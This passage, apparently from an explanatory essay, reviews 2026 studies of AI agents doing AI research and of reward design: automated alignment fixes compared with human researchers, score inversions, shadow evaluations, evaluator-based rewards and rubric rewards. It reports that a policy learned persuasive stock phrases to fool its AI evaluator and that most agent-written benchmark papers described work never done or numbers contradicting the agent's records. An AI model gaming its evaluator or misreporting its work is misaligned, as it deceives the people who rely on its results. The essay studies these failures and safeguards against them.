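| Method near the middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard, though with only four methods tested per problem, a small gain at the top would be hard to detect.

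The score also didn't measure side effects. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 percentage points. On all ten problems, the winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This looks more encouraging than the trial on Sonnet 4, but the 65% is a validation score, because the AI auditor's ratings both guided the search and supplied the final result.

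### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven problems.

The size of the agents' lead over the researchers depends on which results are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' average counts only the best result from each run, while the researchers' average counts all their ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

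The people also had one attempt and saw no scores, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and reported the highest score. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, so their advantage may come mostly from repeated attempts. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities, and a few rounds of feedback might have fixed some of these ideas. Chen and colleagues accept these limits and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

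Trying again is cheap for agents because model use costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers were paid. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results in 30 runs.

### When the average prefers the wrong candidate

A score can mislead even when nobody has cheated, partly because it measures a particular program, while researchers usually want to know about the idea behind it. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared programs selected for their high scores with new programs based on the same ideas. Across 31 prediction tasks, the selected programs scored about 0.4 percentage points higher. This small difference could change the ranking of ideas that are nearly tied.

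An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a hospital's test data contain 900 adults and 100 children, and its current model is right for 80% of each group. An agent proposes two replacements.

| | Adults | Children | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 60% | 81.6% |
| Model B | 81% | 81% | 81.0% |

Model A has the higher overall score, although it is much worse for children. Training on this score would favour A. More test data would not change this, because A really is better on average.

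Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, call this an inversion and describe a case from climate-related research in which an agent was improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, so an easy way to raise the score was to lower the predictions in general. This made the predictions less accurate for boreal forests, which do burn.

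| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The difference in global score is within the noise, but the aggressive version does more than 20 times as much damage to the boreal regions. An agent that selects by global score would choose the aggressive version.

Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent should not make the final choice, since it has been optimising the misleading score. Instructions in the prompt also have no effect once the agent has stopped. They instead use a separate program that monitors the run and gives a language model the regional results. It can reject the top scorer or restart an agent that stopped too early. In this case it chose the gentler version. The clearest evidence is one run on a task that was likely to produce an inversion, so it doesn't show how common the problem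 is.

A different formula can sometimes prevent the problem. The geometric mean of the two groups' accuracies would rank Model B (81%) above Model A (71%). But somebody has to decide beforehand to treat children and adults as separate groups.

### Research with no metric

In the fire study, a better-chosen number would have identified the right candidate, but for many research questions no such number exists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "shadow evaluations". An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

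They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

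The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the second question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

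Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Those agents ran on Opus 4.8, as did the agents in the study of ten alignment failures. In the alignment study, the agents could use a score after every attempt to decide whether to continue, but in the Kirgis study they had to decide for themselves which evidence would settle the question. The two studies also set different standards, so the contrast is only suggestive.

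The agents got feedback from AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A reliable AI reviewer could in principle supply training rewards for research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

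Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members were already sceptical that self-improving AI was imminent. When the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) objects that an older model's result is weak evidence about newer ones. Shadow evaluations are also too slow to serve as training rewards, since an expert may need days to review one paper.

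### An AI evaluator with a few true answers

An AI evaluator is fast enough for training, and a small amount of ground truth can keep it from going wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes a method, RLME, in which an evaluator model receives the policy's output and a general question, such as "Is the answer correct?". The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to "yes".

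They first tested it on school mathematics problems, with the policy acting as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. With longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the evaluator accepted them. Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators did not prevent the collapse.

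Adding the true answer to some of the evaluator's prompts did help. The policy has no access to these answers, so it can't predict when a persuasive wrong answer will fail. The table gives an invented example of how this changes the average reward.

| | Probability of "yes", true answer hidden | Probability of "yes", true answer shown | Average reward, never shown | Average reward, shown 10% of the time |
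|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wrong answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Plain correct answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

In the experiment, accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the true answer for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly at 1%. Needing so few true answers would greatly reduce the cost of labels, but every problem in the experiment had a single right answer. It is unclear whether true answers to some mathematics problems would keep an evaluator reliable when it scores essays or research plans.

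An evaluator can also reward qualities that an answer key doesn't measure. In another experiment, each problem came with the correct answer during training and a random answer during testing. Policies rewarded for correctness learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A policy rewarded for solutions that followed logically from the question still solved over 80% of the test problems.

Adding a second goal can lower the score on the original one. Rentschler and Roberts combined a reward for matching the reference answer with one for staying faithful to a given text. The combined reward raised accuracy on a faithfulness test from 61.8% with matching alone to 70.4%, but lowered average accuracy on the original reading tasks from 62.1% to 57.0%. Almost two thirds of that loss came from one of the eight datasets.

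### Rubrics with human priorities

People can also decide what counts as good work and leave the scoring to a model. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for small web applications, where many different applications can meet the same request. People set the general principles, the priorities and how serious different faults were. A language model then wrote a rubric for each request, and an AI judge read the code to see which requirements the application met.

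Code with an invalid format or source errors earns 0, and code that would fail when run earns 0.1. For any other application,

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − total penalty)

If an application misses requirements with penalties of 0.3 and 0.1, it earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.68. The judge also identifies the code responsible for each fault, so training can change those parts more strongly when the whole application scores below its group's average.

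| Training | Benchmark tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| Reward only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward and targeted updates | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing rubric reward had almost no effect, probably because few outputs met every requirement. The full method improved results in five of six categories but lowered the pass rate for tools from 31.6% to 24.1%. People don't have to label each output, but the reward still depends on how a model interprets their rules.

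For research, experts may have to write the conditions for each problem. Scientists at US national laboratories did so for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write a follow-up to an existing paper. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions for its problem. An all-or-nothing reward would have given every paper 0, so GRPO would have had no differences in reward to train on.

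Partial credit would provide a learning signal, but only if something also checks that the work is real. In the same benchmark, 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.
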